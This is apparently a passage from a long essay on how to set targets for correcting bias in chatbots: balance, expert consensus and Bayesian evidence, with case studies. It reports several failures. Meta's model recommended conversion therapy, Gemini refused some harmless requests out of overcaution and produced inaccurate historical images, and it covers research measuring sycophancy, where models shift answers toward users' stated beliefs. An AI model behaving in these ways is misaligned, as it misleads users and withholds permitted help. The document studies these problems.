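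The two sets of results may differ because a plain sentence is easier to absorb than a table, or because most people have already heard what climate scientists think. Koehler used no scientific topics and avoided subjects people have strong opinions about. He also cites research on vaccines in which the numbers worked better beside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. A chatbot that describes a fringe position should therefore say outright how little support it has, because mentioning a percentage in passing may not be enough.

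### When "both sides" is the wrong aim

Meta made balance an explicit goal when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reports that the company said leading language models had historically leaned left, and that it wanted Llama to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Meta also said Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for the previous version.

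GLAAD, an American organisation that campaigns for LGBTQ people, thought the phrase "both sides" was a red flag and tested the model. In *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It*, Jenni Olson of GLAAD told Hendrix (2026) that the testers asked for help with "unwanted same-sex attraction". People who are struggling with their own feelings use this phrase, as do promoters of conversion therapy, which is supposed to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The first reply described conversion therapy as harmful and suggested places to find support, but the replies to the second and third prompts directed the user toward the therapy. The Advocate's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy* quotes the words "some individuals explore: Conversion therapy" from one of them. The model also recommended several providers, with a caveat that the treatment was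 controversial.

That caveat may also have been misleading. Every major medical and psychiatric association has condemned conversion therapy, and a reader who learns only that it is "controversial" could easily conclude that doctors disagree about it. Dixon and Clarke's readers drew the same false conclusion about vaccines. In this case, the reader might be a frightened teenager who has also been shown the name of a provider.

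GLAAD is a campaigning organisation, and its handful of conversations can't show how often the model gave such answers. They also don't establish that Meta's pursuit of balance was the cause. The model may have learned from websites where "unwanted same-sex attraction" appears next to advertisements for the therapy. Meta's own rules forbid promoting it, and Olson said that GLAAD didn't know whether the model still did so. GLAAD's test is still a useful warning, because a check that scored only the first reply, as Anthropic's test of even-handedness does, would have missed the problem.

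If the pursuit of balance was the cause, the target was wrong. Whether a treatment harms patients is a medical question, and correcting more skilfully toward "both sides" would have made the answer worse, because a perfectly balanced answer would have given the case for conversion therapy half the space. GLAAD's *Build for Everyone* (2026) includes a case study of AI and misinformation about conversion therapy. According to Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026), GLAAD's chief executive, Sarah Kate Ellis, writes in the report that "neutrality is no longer an option". That is right as a rule for medical facts, but a model can tell users plainly that the therapy is harmful and still describe both sides of a debate about whether the state should ban it.

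### Variety in the wrong pictures

Google's image generator had a different problem in February 2024, because its aim suited most of the requests it received. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature, part of its Gemini chatbot, to show a range of people because it has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players or of a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity.

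It did so even when users asked for a particular historical group. The results included racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white US Founding Fathers (MobileSyrup, 2024). Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

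A uniform shift has this weakness because it pushes every case the same way. The target for the dog walker is the variety of people who walk dogs, while the target for the soldiers is the historical record. A push toward variety makes the picture of the dog walker more representative but the picture of the soldiers less accurate. The average over all requests could improve while the historical pictures got worse.

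The pictures probably misled few adults about the Nazis, since users recognised the mistake at once and complained. A child doing homework on a less familiar army might not have noticed anything odd. Google stopped generating images of people about three weeks after the feature's launch. Michigan Public (2024) quotes a memo in which the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased responses "completely unacceptable" and promised new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. Google kept the aim of showing a range of people when a request leaves the choice open, which was sensible because its mistake was applying that aim to the wrong requests.

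Gemini's text answers had a similar problem that month. Free Systems recounts that when a user asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Leaving the judgment to the user is reasonable for a question about two election candidates, but absurd here. Google soon fixed the answer, but fixing one answer doesn't teach a model which other questions call for neutrality. Hall, who wrote the account, calls it enormously difficult to decide where the evidence is settled.

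### An even tone over skewed sources

A chatbot can have a suitable target, apply it to the right questions and still mislead people because its information comes from slanted sources. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Its analysts checked 168 answers about American elections from seven chatbots for citations of websites that resemble local newspapers but have political backers. The Alaska Navigator, for example, belongs to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans. Another, The Alaska Independent, has a name so similar to that of a local news outlet, the Juneau Independent, that the outlet told its readers the two had no connection.

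About 48% of the answers (81) cited at least one of these sites. Only one answer labeled a site as partisan. In 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, although other links sometimes followed. A voter could read a calm summary of a Senate race without learning that one side's allies had supplied the material.

The rates ranged from 71% for ChatGPT to 29% for Grok. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the difference between Copilot's 54% and Claude's 50% is a single answer. The analysts built their prompts around twelve partisan sites, six on each side, so chatbots may cite such sites less often when people ask ordinary questions. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36% of answers and right-leaning ones in 12%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so the imbalance may reflect the supply of articles rather than any preference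 in the models. The audit recorded citations but didn't measure whether anyone believed them.

Tests of neutral wording are poorly suited to finding this fault, because a grader that compares the depth and engagement of two replies can pass both without checking who published the facts in them. Rewriting the answers in more moderate language wouldn't help, and might make the borrowed material more convincing. The chatbot needs to use better sources or show users who is behind the ones it has. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini for $4.95 a month. The extension is only a partial remedy because only subscribers see the warnings.

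### What one-sided answers cost

One-sided answers can mislead people just as badly. The economists in Koehler's study were almost evenly divided on the minimum wage, so a chatbot that quoted only one side would misrepresent their opinions. His results also suggest that quoting both sides does little harm when experts are divided. The paired comments barely changed how much agreement people saw on those questions, and did most of their harm on questions where experts agreed.

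One-sidedness can also reduce trust, since readers who think a source is slanted may dismiss even its accurate claims. Hall's survey showed that Americans of every party prefer unslanted answers. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested whether a language model could win back such readers by removing the slant. In their first experiment, 179 Republicans read ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. The researchers had chosen the headlines that conservatives in a pilot study trusted least. Each participant saw some headlines in their original wording and others in which the model had replaced emotive words with milder ones.

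The milder words didn't change how trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed, or how willing participants were to consider the point of view. In a second experiment, the model changed both the headlines' wording and how they framed the issue. This time conservatives gave higher ratings on all three measures, and liberals didn't react against the new versions.

Partisans tend to see even balanced coverage as hostile to their side, and the reason has long been debated. The experiment's second result suggests that they are partly reacting to the text, and not only out of party loyalty, which rewriting could not change. Removing a slant may therefore make readers more open to what an article says.

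Feroz and Kunst also had six OpenAI models play the participants, matching their ages, politics and other details. In the first experiment, all six models responded to the milder wording, which had no effect on real readers. In the second, three models predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur. A developer who relied on such simulations to judge neutrality could ship a correction that works only on other models.

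Neither experiment tested whether readers ended up with truer beliefs. The participants judged only opinion headlines from a single channel. Greater trust is a benefit only if the new version is at least as accurate as the old one, which isn't guaranteed. Feroz and Kunst cite earlier research in which language models, asked to remove bias from news articles, often introduced factual errors and changed the meaning.

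## Correcting toward expert consensus

A developer who doesn't want to give a fringe view half the space can correct a model toward what experts think. The developer has to decide who counts as an expert, collect the experts' judgments and pool them into a target.

The method of pooling expert ratings can alone reverse the direction of a correction. Suppose five doctors rate a treatment +0.9, +0.8, +0.8, +0.7 and −0.7 on a scale from −1 to +1. Their mean rating is +0.5 and their median is +0.8, so a model that rates the treatment +0.6 is too high by the mean and too low by the median. If the developer decides that the fifth doctor isn't an expert on this illness and excludes that rating, the mean rises to +0.8, the same as the median.

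The average can also be a rating that no expert gave. If half the panel gives +0.8 and the other half gives −0.8, the mean is zero. In that case the whole distribution is a better target than the mean, and a model that met it would tell the user that experts disagree and why.

### Counting climate scientists

Researchers have measured consensus on climate change in three main ways: through official statements, counts of papers and surveys of scientists.

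The best-known official statements of expert consensus come from the IPCC, which in 2021 called it "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet. More than 200 scientists wrote that report, and governments approved its summary line by line. IPCC reports give separate confidence levels for many findings, so a developer can set one target for heatwaves and another for hurricanes. But the reports appear years apart, and governments can press for softer wording.

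In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, Cook and colleagues (2013) had volunteers read 11,944 abstracts published between 1991 and 2011. About 33% endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66% took no position. The famous 97% is the share of endorsements among abstracts that took a position. Leaving out the rest makes sense because scientists don't restate in every abstract what their field already accepts, such as that the earth goes round the sun in astronomy, though critics object that it turns a third into near-unanimity. When the team asked scientists to rate their own full papers, the share with no position fell to about 36%, and agreement among the rest was still 97%.

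*Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature* (Lynas, Houlton and Perry, 2021) sampled 3,000 of the 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical. Its headline figure counts papers that take no position as part of the consensus, but excluding them also gives more than 99%.

With a survey, researchers don't have to guess what silence means, but the result depends on who receives the questionnaire. Myers and colleagues (2021) found in *Consensus revisited* that 91% of the earth scientists who responded thought humans were causing most of the warming. Among 153 respondents whose climate expertise the team had confirmed, the figure was 98.7%.

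All these measures agree so closely that a developer could use any of them to decide whether a model should attribute warming to people. The two counts cover only that question, so they would be little help on how fast the seas will rise. Agreement of 97% also doesn't mean the claim has a 97% probability of being true. If 100 scientists each think a claim is 60% likely to be true, a yes-or-no poll could show unanimous support for it.

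### Choosing whom to trust

Developers who pick a panel are rarely experts in its subject. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls such a person a novice and asks, in *Experts* (2001), how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. By his definition, an expert has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can use them to answer new questions. A novice can't directly check whether someone meets this definition, and someone with a reputation for expertise may not be an expert.

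Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings from people in the field, signs of bias, and past success. The arguments are of limited help because they usually rest on premises that only a specialist can assess. A novice can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't, but a well-coached witness can create the same impression.

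Financial interests are much easier to detect than a bias that a whole field shares, because the colleagues who vouch for an expert have the shared bias too. As an example of financial bias, Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

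Past success may be the best evidence of expertise, because anybody can later check some claims that only experts can make today. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Predicting it takes an astronomer, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Developers could choose panels by past success in subjects where predictions can later be checked, such as drug trials, but not for claims about the causes of the First World War, which no future event will confirm or refute in this way.

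### How far to defer

Having found an expert, a novice still has to decide how far to follow her. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines complete deference with a weather forecaster. If she gives rain a probability of 60%, so do I. In general, if P is my probability, P′ is the expert's and H is any claim about the weather, then

P(H | the expert has P′) = P′(H).

This is a correction of strength 1 toward a panel of one. The philosopher Elga thinks such a correction is rarely justified. For example, if the forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, I would conclude that she had lost her mind.

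I may also know something that she doesn't. In Elga's example, I have been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, unaware of this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. I should adopt the probability that she would give if she knew. Writing X for my extra information, the rule becomes

P(H | the expert has P′) = P′(H | X).

If a large trial is published after a panel of doctors has voted on a treatment, the target for the model should be the rating the doctors would give after reading the trial. That rating is harder to find out than the one they gave, and a developer who guesses at it is partly judging the evidence without the doctors' help.

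Elga also considers advisers who are only as good as oneself, and argues that their opinions deserve equal weight. Suppose two friends watch a long series of horse races without being told the results, and often disagree about which horse won. If one of them assumes she is 70% likely to be right whenever they disagree, by the end of the day she will be confident that she is the better judge, although her only evidence is her own opinion. A developer makes the same mistake if it overrules experts whenever its own reading differs and counts each disagreement as another expert error.

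Elga says that if 99 people whom I consider my equals independently reach a different answer from mine, their view should far outweigh my own. This seems to require giving up almost every controversial opinion. He replies that people seldom regard their opponents in politics and ethics as equals. For example, Ann disagrees with Beth about abortion, but she also thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion either.

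That reply lets Ann keep her convictions, but it shows a weakness of consensus targets. A developer can use the same reasoning to exclude from the panel anyone who has been "wrong" about related questions, and then report that the experts all agree.

### What agreement is worth

Elga's 99 people work independently, and the argument depends on that. Suppose that four experts each put the probability that a treatment works at 70%, and that before seeing any evidence they all thought the chances were even. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, so each expert's evidence has multiplied the odds by 7/3. If each has run a separate trial, Bayes' rule lets us multiply the four results:

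(7/3)⁴ = 2401/81 ≈ 29.6.

If four experts start from even odds and each reaches a probability of 70% from separate evidence, the combined odds are about 29.6 to 1, a probability of 97%. If all four have read the same trial, there is only one piece of evidence and the probability stays at 70%. With two trials, each read by two of the experts, it is about 84%.

The four opinions average 70% in every case, so a developer who uses the average as the target will set it too low unless the opinions all rest on the same evidence. The right target also depends on what the experts believed before they saw the evidence. If they already thought the treatment was 70% likely to work, four answers of 70% would mean that the evidence had not changed their estimates.

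Ratings behave similarly. If n experts are equally accurate and any two of them have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 100 is worth about two.

Goldman makes the point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Goldman argues more generally that a second expert's agreement is evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. If she would agree 80% of the time either way, her agreement tells us nothing about whether he is right. If she would agree 90% of the time when he is right and 30% when he is wrong, her agreement triples the odds that he is right. A small group of careful critics can therefore outweigh a large group who copy one another.

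In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Copied opinions might sometimes count as evidence. For example, a doctor who always follows one colleague may have chosen him shrewdly, in which case her loyalty is some evidence of his skill. But a developer would have to know how she chose him before counting her opinion this way.

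Replacing the experts with a panel of AI models makes the problem worse. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, warn that when models with similar designs or training data debate one another, they can reinforce a shared error until most of them accept it. Their own method combines several adjusted versions of a single model, which made answers less sensitive to leading questions. But these versions all learned from the same text, so they may still share errors that don't depend on a question's wording.

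### The airborne virus

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media: "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." It described claims to the contrary as misinformation and said the virus spread mainly through droplets that people cough or sneeze out and that soon fall to the ground.

That July, 239 scientists published an appeal for health authorities to recognise that people could also catch the virus from tiny particles that float in indoor air. The WHO then accepted that this couldn't be ruled out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It described such transmission more plainly in April 2021 and used the word "airborne" that December. Its chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, later said the WHO should have done this much earlier.

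Part of the dispute was over words, since infection specialists reserved "airborne" for diseases such as measles that spread easily over long distances. But denying that the virus was airborne had practical consequences, because people who think a virus travels only in heavy droplets will wash their hands and keep their distance, and may see no reason to open a window.

If a developer had corrected a model to fully match the WHO's position in March 2020, the model would have told users that the true claim that COVID-19 is airborne was misinformation. Surveying experts might not have helped, because the result would have depended on which experts the developer asked. Many specialists in hospital infection believed the virus spread mainly through droplets, while physicists and engineers who study airborne particles were much more likely to reject that view.

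The droplet view also had less independent support than it seemed to. Medical guidance commonly treated particles larger than five micrometres as droplets that fall quickly, although much larger ones can stay in the air. Randall, Marr and colleagues later traced the figure to an apparent confusion with tuberculosis research, where it described particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Like Goldman's followers, the textbooks and agencies that repeated the figure for decades added little evidence for it.

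The WHO's worst mistake was arguably its certainty. Saying "We have no good evidence yet that it is airborne" would have been easier to defend at the time, and a model that repeated that statement wouldn't have told anyone the question was settled.

### The rewritten page on vaccines and autism

The WHO was slow to follow some of the relevant scientists. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) broke with almost all the scientists who study vaccines and autism when it rewrote its page on the subject on 19 November 2025.

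HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025) reports that the CDC had for years told readers that research showed "no link" between vaccines and autism. *CDC Updates Website Page to Implicate Vaccines in Autism* (Fitch, 2025) quotes the new text, in which the CDC calls the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" because studies haven't ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines do. The CDC also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link.

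By the CDC's new standard, the statement that bread doesn't cause autism isn't evidence-based either, because no set of studies can rule out every possible effect of anything.

The agency's own scientists don't seem to have made the change. Demetre Daskalakis, who had recently resigned as head of its immunization centre, said the new text had completely blindsided them, according to The Atlanta Voice. The CDC answers to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines. Autism researchers rejected the new wording, and The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* describes growing distrust of the agency among them. Nine months later, Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link, according to *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026).

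A developer who used the CDC's page as the target would have had to make its model less accurate overnight, although researchers' views hadn't changed. A count of papers or a survey of autism researchers would have given the same target as the day before. The page also didn't provide a consistent target, because the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed at the top with an asterisk. NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) quotes the footnote, in which the CDC explains that it had agreed with the chair of a Senate committee to leave the heading there.

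### What chatbots did

ChatGPT apparently didn't follow the CDC on whether the measles vaccine causes autism. In October 2026, staff at a University of Pennsylvania research centre asked it questions that a hesitant parent might ask about the vaccine. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the CDC for the recommended number of doses, but answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine doesn't cause autism. When the staff asked for important papers on the vaccine's risks, ChatGPT said it would separate real side effects from findings that other researchers had later contradicted, but it listed no papers.

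This informal test of one chatbot doesn't show why ChatGPT departed from the CDC on autism. Its answer may be based on the evidence in the whole scientific literature, or on the many older pages where the CDC and others denied a link. The second explanation is less reassuring, because a model that relies on the number of older pages would also be slow to reflect a sudden change that was justified.

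*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) includes a larger test of answers about vaccine safety. Its scale runs from 0, for an anti-vaccine answer, to 10, for the consensus that vaccines are safe and effective. The researchers fixed 10 as the target before collecting data. When users disclosed nothing about their own views, GPT averaged 9.80, Mistral 9.62, Claude 8.44 and Grok 6.98. Grok's answers shifted strongly toward whatever the user believed about vaccines, while GPT's and Mistral's barely moved and Claude's didn't move at all.

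Grok's result is worrying because a parent who already distrusts vaccines gets the least correction. Claude's lower score is harder to interpret. The target is at the very end of the scale, so a model can miss it in only one direction, and an answer that mentions a rare but real side effect might lose points for being accurate. GPT-5.5 was also the only grader, and the GPT model scored highest.

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched the chatbot America.gov, promising answers "only from official government sources". Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked it 37 questions on vaccines, autism and other subjects, and reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026) that it got some right and some wrong. Restricting a chatbot to official sources keeps out a lot of nonsense,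 but it also removes the material that could show when an official source is mistaken.

Ordinary chatbots also cite few authorities, at least in mental health. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), models recommending mental health treatments cited the US Food and Drug Administration, which belongs to the same department as the CDC, in 19.9% of their answers and other countries' regulators in fewer than 0.1%. The models rarely mentioned the bodies that write clinical guidelines. A citation doesn't prove that a model based its advice on the source, but a developer who wanted a consensus target would do better to draw on authorities from several countries.

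### Grading models with expert panels

Some developers and researchers ask experts to judge the models' answers instead of using published statements. For a study in *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 health questions in February 2025 and had two experts rate the answers. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports that the experts rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

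The researchers wrote questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation, as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains, and the models are now old, so these figures don't mean that half of all chatbot health answers are bad. For many questions, the researchers had also chosen the correct answer in advance, based on scientific consensus, so the two experts were partly applying a target that others had set.

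Experts are too slow and expensive to read millions of answers, so companies have tried to turn their judgments into criteria that a program can apply. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors wrote criteria for judging replies in 5,000 health conversations, and a language model checks each reply against them. OpenAI has an interest in how its own products score, although it published the test so that others could run it.

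Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, is trying something similar for politics and breaking news. It has recruited experts from both American parties, with careers in intelligence, journalism, research and foreign policy, and trains language models to grade answers the way those experts would. In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist whose survey measured perceived slant, argues that AI companies lack the expertise to judge such answers and that governments shouldn't try. He wants chatbots to present the strongest case for each side when an issue is contested, and to give a clear answer when the evidence is overwhelming.

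Hall advises Forum AI, so he has an interest in persuading companies that they need outside judges. His article includes no figures on how often the trained models agree with the experts, or how often the experts agree with each other. A panel with members from both parties protects against one kind of shared bias, but people who have spent their careers in the same Washington institutions may share others.

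Their records may not be impressive either. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, their forecasts were less accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. A panel like Forum AI's may still be good at spotting a missing argument or an unreliable source, but Tetlock's results are a reason not to treat its predictions about a war as a target.

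### The alternative is the developer's own judgment

Experts make mistakes, but a developer who rejects their consensus usually replaces it with their own reading of the evidence. Most AI engineers can't tell a well-run vaccine trial from a badly run one. They are novices in Goldman's sense, and their employer may also profit from a particular answer.

In March 2020, a developer deciding whether to follow the WHO didn't know, as we do now, which of its critics were right. Some were right that the virus spread through floating particles, but others that spring were promoting hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that turned out not to help COVID-19 patients, or insisting that the virus was no worse than flu. To overrule the WHO about floating particles but not about the drug, a developer would have needed some way to tell which critics were right. Following the consensus on all three questions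 would have given one wrong answer, compared with two from following the critics.

The CDC's new page is a different kind of case, because a developer could see that something was wrong without evaluating any studies. The agency's former officials, researchers in the field and the agency's own earlier statements all contradicted the page, and a novice can compare several measures of consensus like these.

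This defence of consensus is weaker when whoever reads the evidence isn't a novice. A capable model can go through thousands of trials much faster than a panel can, and it may detect a copied error like the five-micrometre threshold. But the developer is correcting the model because its evaluations may be skewed, and a skewed model could misjudge the trials in the same direction.

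## Correcting toward what the evidence supports

Bayes' rule gives an evidence-weighted prior from two estimates: how plausible a claim was before anyone tested it, and how strongly the test results favour it.

The rule is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim H and evidence E,

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

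The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

### One positive trial

Suppose a herbal remedy for migraine does well in a trial with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Such a trial would come out positive 80% of the time if the remedy worked and 5% of the time if it did nothing. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16, so a positive result multiplies the odds that the remedy works by 16, whatever they were before.

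| Probability before the trial | After one positive trial | After a second, independent one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.9% | 72.1% |
| 10% | 64.0% | 96.6% |
| 30% | 87.3% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 94.1% | 99.6% |

Counting confirms the first row, though it looks wrong to many people. If 100 of 10,000 remedies work, trials would come out positive for 80 of those and for 495 of the 9,900 that don't. So 80 of the 575 positive results, or 14%, would be correct.

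A model that gives the remedy a 50% chance of working, as a neutral starting point, is in effect assuming that half of all such remedies work. A single positive trial then raises its estimate to 94%. If only one in 100 such remedies works, about 86% of those the model rates at 94% after a positive trial will be ineffective.

Models can do this arithmetic. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave them problems with these same error rates and priors of 1%, 10% and 30%. Prompting the models to work through the update in short steps brought their error close to the minimum. Asking for several weighted estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. These problems included the prior, but a user who asks about a migraine remedy doesn't supply one.

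Models are less reliable when evidence arrives piece by piece. Bayes' rule combines evidence by multiplication, so the order of the evidence shouldn't matter. But in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models deciding whether to convict a defendant had sharply lower conviction rates when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Order still made a difference when the models were prompted to follow Bayes' rule.

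### Shrinking an estimate

Many evaluations are about how well something works rather than whether it works. Suppose a trial estimates a treatment's effect as y, with standard error s. Before the trial, the plausible effects centred on a prior mean μ with a spread (standard deviation) of τ. If both follow normal curves, the best estimate is a weighted average:

target = w·y + (1 − w)·μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

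Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls a noisy estimate toward the prior mean. With an estimate of 0.40, a standard error of 0.20 and a prior spread of 0.10, the trial's weight w is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and the prior mean gets the remaining 0.8. For the same trial, a prior mean of 0 gives a target rating of 0.08, while a prior mean of 0.30 gives 0.32, which is four times as high.

Zero and the expert consensus are both choices of prior mean. A developer who picks zero is claiming that treatments like this one usually do little, and one who picks 0.30, the effect experts expected, is claiming that the experts were about right. Applying either target at full strength is equivalent to setting the prior's spread, τ, to 0, so no trial, however large, could change the rating. With τ at 0.10, a trial that estimated an effect of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.05 would give a rating of 0.32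 from the first prior and 0.38 from the second. More precise trials would bring the two ratings closer together.

Shrinkage has the same form as the correction formula, with the trial's estimate as m, the prior mean as t and 1 − w (here 0.8) as the strength λ. But the strength now depends on how noisy the trial is and how much such effects vary. A developer can estimate that variation from related problems, as *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) does.

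*Meta-analysis with a single study* (van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman, 2025) estimates a prior for medicine from 18,368 trials in the Cochrane database of systematic reviews. Half of the treatments had average effects smaller than 0.28 standard deviations, which doctors would usually call small. In the paper's example, a trial finds an effect of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.7. The prior shrinks the estimate of the effect in that trial to 0.24, with a 72% probability that the effect is above zero.

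They tested the method on simulated trials that resembled the real ones. Shrinkage cut the typical error from 0.38 to 0.29, an improvement that would otherwise require at least 71% more patients. It helped most with statistically significant results, which tend to exaggerate effects because a lucky trial is more likely to reach significance. The unadjusted estimates overstated the size of those effects by 0.21 on average, while the shrunken ones were off by only 0.01. But shrinkage underestimates unusually large treatment effects.

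Van Zwet and his co-authors centred their prior on zero, although the centre estimated from the data was −0.11, because the sign of an effect is partly arbitrary, depending on whether a trial counts patients who survive or patients who die. They also estimated the prior's spread from thousands of trials, whereas the midpoint of a left-right scale has no comparable evidence to support it.

### Sycophancy as too large an update

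Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, is hard to measure because a user who objects to a model's answer might know something that justifies changing it. To call the change a skew, a researcher has to work out how much the answer should have changed.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, calculate what the evidence supports from the model's own estimates. They ask the model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were going to happen and if it weren't. Bayes' rule turns these answers into the probability the model ought to give once it has the evidence. They then ask the model for that probability directly and measure the gap between its answer and the calculated one. The questions concern how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral and whether a culture would find it acceptable, so some have no agreed answer.

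The model answers under three conditions. In the first, nobody gives an opinion. In the second, the prompt mentions that a named person expects the outcome, and in the third, that the user does. Since another person's opinion provides a little evidence, the fair comparison is between the second and third conditions, which differ only in who holds the opinion.

All six models in the main comparison moved further toward an opinion when it was the user's than when it was a third party's. The extra shift would turn a probability of 50% into 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and into 76% for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model. GPT-4o mini moved a good deal in total, but about four fifths of that movement also occurred when the opinion was a third party's. A test without the third-party condition would have counted all of it as sycophancy.

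The models' answers also typically differed from Bayes' rule by 20 to 45 percentage points before anyone gave an opinion. Adding the user's opinion changed these errors by less than 6 points, and sometimes reduced them. If a model had reacted too weakly to the evidence, the user's opinion could happen to move it closer to the right answer. Removing only the sycophancy would then make its answers less accurate.

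Where they knew the true outcomes, Atwell and colleagues also adjusted the model's priors to match, then multiplied the odds of its later estimates by the same factor as the prior odds. For example, if a prior of 50% should have been 20%, the odds fall to a quarter of what they were, and a later estimate of 80% becomes 50%. This reduced the error, but adjusting only the priors increased it. The team also used two methods to train Llama 3.2 1B toward its own Bayesian answers. Both brought it closer to Bayes' rule. Both also reduced its sycophancy, though one did so under only one of the two ways of asking for a probability.

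BASIL measures consistency, which is a weaker standard than correctness. A model that starts from 50% for every herbal remedy and moves to 94% after one positive trial would get a perfect score. The method can detect a faulty update but not a faulty prior, unless someone has outcomes to check the prior against.

In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) designed their test so that the right update is close to zero and doesn't need to be calculated. They chose 349 claims about which users are unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, wrote prompts that express belief or doubt without giving reasons, and had two other models discard any prompt that contained new evidence. Other models then estimated the probability that each prompt and each reply conveyed. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds on the user's, so a score of 20 means that the reply's log-odds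 shift by a fifth as much as the user's.

Log-odds are the natural scale because evidence multiplies odds. Moving from 50% to 55% takes a likelihood ratio of 1.2, while moving from 95% to 99% takes 5.2, although the second move is smaller in percentage points.

In conversation, current flagship models scored from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, scores ranged from 17 to 70, and Fable 5 scored 19. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed most of the problem. A model that is wrong in the same way whatever the user believes would score zero, so a zero doesn't show that a model is accurate.

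### Corrections that stop a model from learning

A simple way to make a model less sycophantic is to make it stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopted one from a source that the prompt described as reliable, such as a textbook. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the reliable source 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed them 78% and 98% of the time. Opus looks much better than Sonnet if only the user's suggestions are counted, but it was also far less likely to follow the reliable source.

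Instructions not to be sycophantic made the models accept fewer false claims from users, but also fewer good corrections. When Shapira and colleagues switched off 1,000 of the billions of weights in two small open models, choosing ones that supported sycophancy, those models also accepted fewer good corrections. The wish to please seems to explain little of this agreement, since the frontier models followed users' false claims about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer.

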